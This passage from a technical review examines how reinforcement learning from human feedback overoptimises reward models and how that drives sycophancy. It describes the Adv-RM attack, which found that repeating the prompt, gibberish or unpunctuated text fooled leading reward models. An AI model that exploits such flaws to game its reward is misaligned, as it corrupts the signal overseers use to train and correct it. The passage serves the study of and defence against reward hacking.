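Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward grew like √log M for M up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, while linear growth in M explained only 57%. Extra labels also helped slowly in Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm, where 67 times as many raised success from 4% to only 10%. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and only selected or reweighted replies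 from the starting model, so their curves leave out any other replies that reinforcement learning might discover.

### Where the labels are thin

McKinney and colleagues found reward models that judged fast running well but guided untrained agents poorly, probably because few labels covered slow movement. Reward models for language models have the opposite weakness and are less accurate on high-scoring outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes reward models fitted to conversations in which crowdworkers chose the better of two replies. On held-out comparisons the predicted probabilities were accurate, and a reply that scored 1 point higher than the other had about a 73% chance of being preferred. But among pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy dropped as the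 threshold rose.

They give three reasons, which their test can't separate: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. Only the second is a gap in coverage. The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on replies from the earliest models, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% on replies from models trained by reinforcement learning.

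A further experiment more closely resembles the frozen-reward tests. The researchers split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies with the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were lower. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. The second model is an imperfect substitute for the simulator's reward, because two models of the same design fitted to similar data can make the same mistakes.

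Both gaps are consistent with a reward model being unreliable where it has few labels. Which gap matters depends on where training starts. A relearner starts at the bottom of the scale and has to pass through clumsy behaviour, so it meets the lower gap. A language model starts with competent replies and moves up, so it reaches the gap at the top. McKinney and colleagues cite the Anthropic result as related work, and here the language-model evidence came first.

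Anthropic's harmlessness data show what can happen when a policy scores near the top of a reward model's range. Crowdworkers trying to provoke bad behaviour had to choose the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few excellent replies to harmful requests. Policies trained on an early version learned to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure, and their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the data.

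The proposed remedy was to collect fresh labels on the current policy's behaviour, as in the Atari experiments. Anthropic collected comparisons from its newest models, refitted the reward model and trained new policies, repeating this about weekly for five weeks. In a controlled test, one policy's reward model used about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models, and another's used the same number drawn equally from early, selected and newly trained models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit came from which models' replies were labelled, not from the number of labels. Because reinforcement learning makes replies less varied, the researchers collected data from several saved versions at once instead of only the newest policy. This also preserves some of the spread that McKinney and colleagues found missing in their long runs.

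Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such rounds from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

In the invented example, a single round to d = 7.4 gains nothing, while two rounds of 3.7 gain 2.6. Each extra round adds less than the last, because log k grows more slowly as k increases. The formula is a projection, since Gao and colleagues did not run the rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

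### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Tien and colleagues' robots failed even though their reward models predicted up to 98% of held-out preferences. The evidence from language models is mixed. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. Their results weakly supported this guess, whereas the control experiments would suggest the opposite.

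Other work supports the control finding. Luo and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Kim and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues to support the claim that ranking accuracy on a fixed test set only imperfectly predicts behaviour after optimisation. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, for example, two reward models scored 83.3% and 84.0% on RewardBench, a public accuracy test, but policies trained on the second kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on the first.

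The difference probably comes from what varied between the models being compared. Gao and colleagues changed the model size and the amount of data but kept the data source the same, so a lower loss meant a generally better model. Lee and colleagues saw the same in robotics, where more accurate versions of one visual reward model trained better policies. The two models with similar RewardBench scores were trained on different kinds of data, because one had also learned from about 1,000 replies chosen to expose its errors. A benchmark with few such replies can't measure the improvement.

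### Training a policy to find the errors

Those replies came from a method called Adv-RM, which searches for overrated text much as Reddy and colleagues' ReQueST searched for overrated trajectories. Adv-RM combines two of ReQueST's separate searches, for high predicted reward and for disagreement among models. It takes the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and a second model, $R_2$, and trains a language model by reinforcement learning to maximise

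$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where T(x) is the average score of the starting policy's replies to the same prompt. Scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a reply that scores 2 on the first model and 1 on the second earns 2 − 10 = −8. A reply that scores 0.5 and −3 earns 30.5. The heavy weight on $R_2$ steers the search towards replies that the second model considers terrible, instead of good replies on which the models merely disagree about how good.

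The researchers attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful when the target model scored the attacking reply higher than the alternative but the judges preferred the alternative. Four people judged 50 samples per method. The researchers compared their attack with two other methods, replacing words with synonyms and training an ordinary policy on the reward model for three times the best number of steps.

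| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, prolonged | Synonyms | What Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% | repeating the prompt scores highly |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% | gibberish inside a long text scores highly |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% | text without punctuation scores highly |

This confirms that a search can find faults that ordinary training hasn't yet reached. Smaller exploits also appear without a search, so the low rate for prolonged training doesn't mean that ordinary policies are safe. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

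In ReQueST, a user labeled the trajectories that the search found. Adv-RM instead treats the replies it finds as bad and adds them to the training data as rejected replies, each paired with an ordinary reply from the starting policy. This takes no human time, but a good reply that the second model underrates would be mislabeled. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. About 1,000 extra pairs worked best, and more made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled each other. The process takes three times as much computing as ordinary training.

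ReQueST came before *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* and resembles it, but was not its source. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* doesn't cite ReQueST, and takes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the idea of searching for replies on which the reward model and people disagree.

### Ensembles slow the problem

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, averaging five reward networks eliminated the relearning failures. In language models the benefit is smaller. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* summarises earlier experiments, including 2023 papers by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles can slow overoptimisation but can't prevent it. David Krueger co-authored both McKinney and colleagues' paper and the one by Coste and colleagues.

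Averaging helps only as far as the networks make different mistakes. If each of five networks has an error with standard deviation 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+4\rho}{5}}$$

This is 0.77 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.92 for ρ = 0.8. In the earlier illustration, independent errors made it almost impossible for any of the 200 unlabelled cells to beat the best labelled cell. The chance rises to about 5% with ρ = 0.5 and about 28% with ρ = 0.8. Language reward models usually start from similar pretrained networks and learn from the same comparisons, so high correlations are plausible.

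Some methods also lower the reward when the ensemble disagrees, assuming that disagreement marks bad replies. The Adv-RM experiments tested that assumption against a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among the starting policy's replies and −0.70 among the replies that Adv-RM had found. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of a bad reply far from the training data but close to noise near it, where a policy spends the early part of training. It also can't reveal a fault that every network shares.

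### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it's false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model makes it more common. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, with its weights exp(r/β). Let p be the starting share of replies that agree with the false belief, $m_1$ the average of exp(r/β) over those replies, $m_0$ the average over the replies that correct it, and Z the average over all replies. The share of agreeing replies then changes by

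$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

If 20% of replies agree, every agreeing reply scores 1, every correcting reply scores 0.5, and β = 0.5, then $m_1$ is 7.39, $m_0$ is 2.72, Z is 3.65, and the agreeing share rises by 20 points, to 40%. If the starting model almost never agrees, the share changes little because p(1 − p) is close to zero. When β is large, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of reply has the higher mean score.

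This is the rule Luo and colleagues applied to robots. With only two kinds of reply, agreement scores above the overall average exactly when it scores above correction. A low-scoring third kind of reply, such as an evasive answer, could in principle let agreement grow even when it scores below correction, as opening the wrong drawer did on the robot task.

Shapira and colleagues traced the tilt to the labels. It depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, which can favour one kind of reply even when most preferences favour the other. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09, so a perfectly fitted reward model would favour correction on average.

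To see how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong belief, they added such a belief to factual questions, for example as a suggested answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As predicted, increasing N in best-of-N selection made replies more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

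Here too, the text result came first. Luo and colleagues cite it and went further by training policies with reinforcement learning and making most of their predictions beforehand. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing, a penalty of β log($m_1/m_0$) on agreeing replies. In the example, the penalty is 0.5, exactly the gap in scores. They haven't tested it in training, and it needs a detector of agreement, which a policy could learn to fool.

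### A pretrained start, a stand-in for the truth and text without physics

The strict relearning test has no close counterpart for language models, because nobody trains one from random weights on a reward model. Every policy starts from a model that already writes well. This is a gentler condition, and even Wu and colleagues' crude visual rewards improved robots under it. Good results from language models are therefore weaker evidence that the reward is good than a successful relearner would be.

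The KL penalty contributes less to this protection than its prominence suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the size of the penalty, so in their setting the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Anthropic set the penalty to 0.001 per unit of KL divergence, which typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted at most about 0.1 points from the policy's reward.

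A penalty on actions has an advantage in text that it lacked in Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes task, where it missed small changes in dose that added up. When a language model writes a single reply, the state is just the prompt and the text so far. The log-probability of the reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a penalty on tokens is also a penalty on whole replies. Agents that browse websites or run programs lose this advantage because their actions have effects outside the text.

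Replacing the simulator's reward with a larger reward model introduces a different weakness, because the gold model may share the proxy's errors and count them as correct. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron suggest how large this effect can be. People judged 83% of them successful, compared with 71% for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% for Llama 405B, which is from the same family as the reward model under attack. On the other two reward models, which belong to other families, both automatic judges came close to the human figures. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold and proxy models all had the GPT-3 design, while Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen proxies.

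A gold model also can't reveal errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work and give the simulated hand as an example.

The biggest change from robotics to language models is in which states a policy can reach. Christiano and colleagues noted that in their robot tasks a randomly chosen state would usually be impossible to reach, and a reward error in such a state is harmless. A language model can write any string, and it gives almost every string some small probability. The policy is limited by how improbable a reply was under the initial model. A policy that always gives a reply with initial probability q has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from that model. For fifty tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is 345, more than three times as far as Anthropic's policies typically moved. Five such tokens inside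 an otherwise normal reply add about 35, for which Anthropic's penalty is 0.035 points of reward.

A policy still has to sample the gibberish before it can learn from it, and five such tokens in a row have a starting probability of one in 10¹⁵. Best-of-n sampling would essentially never draw them. Reinforcement learning can reach them gradually because each update starts from the previous policy, so one odd token that raises the score becomes common and a second can follow. It can reach an overrated reply if a series of changes, each raising the score, leads there from ordinary text. Adv-RM started with an ordinary instruction-tuned model and found such a route to gibberish that a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highly.
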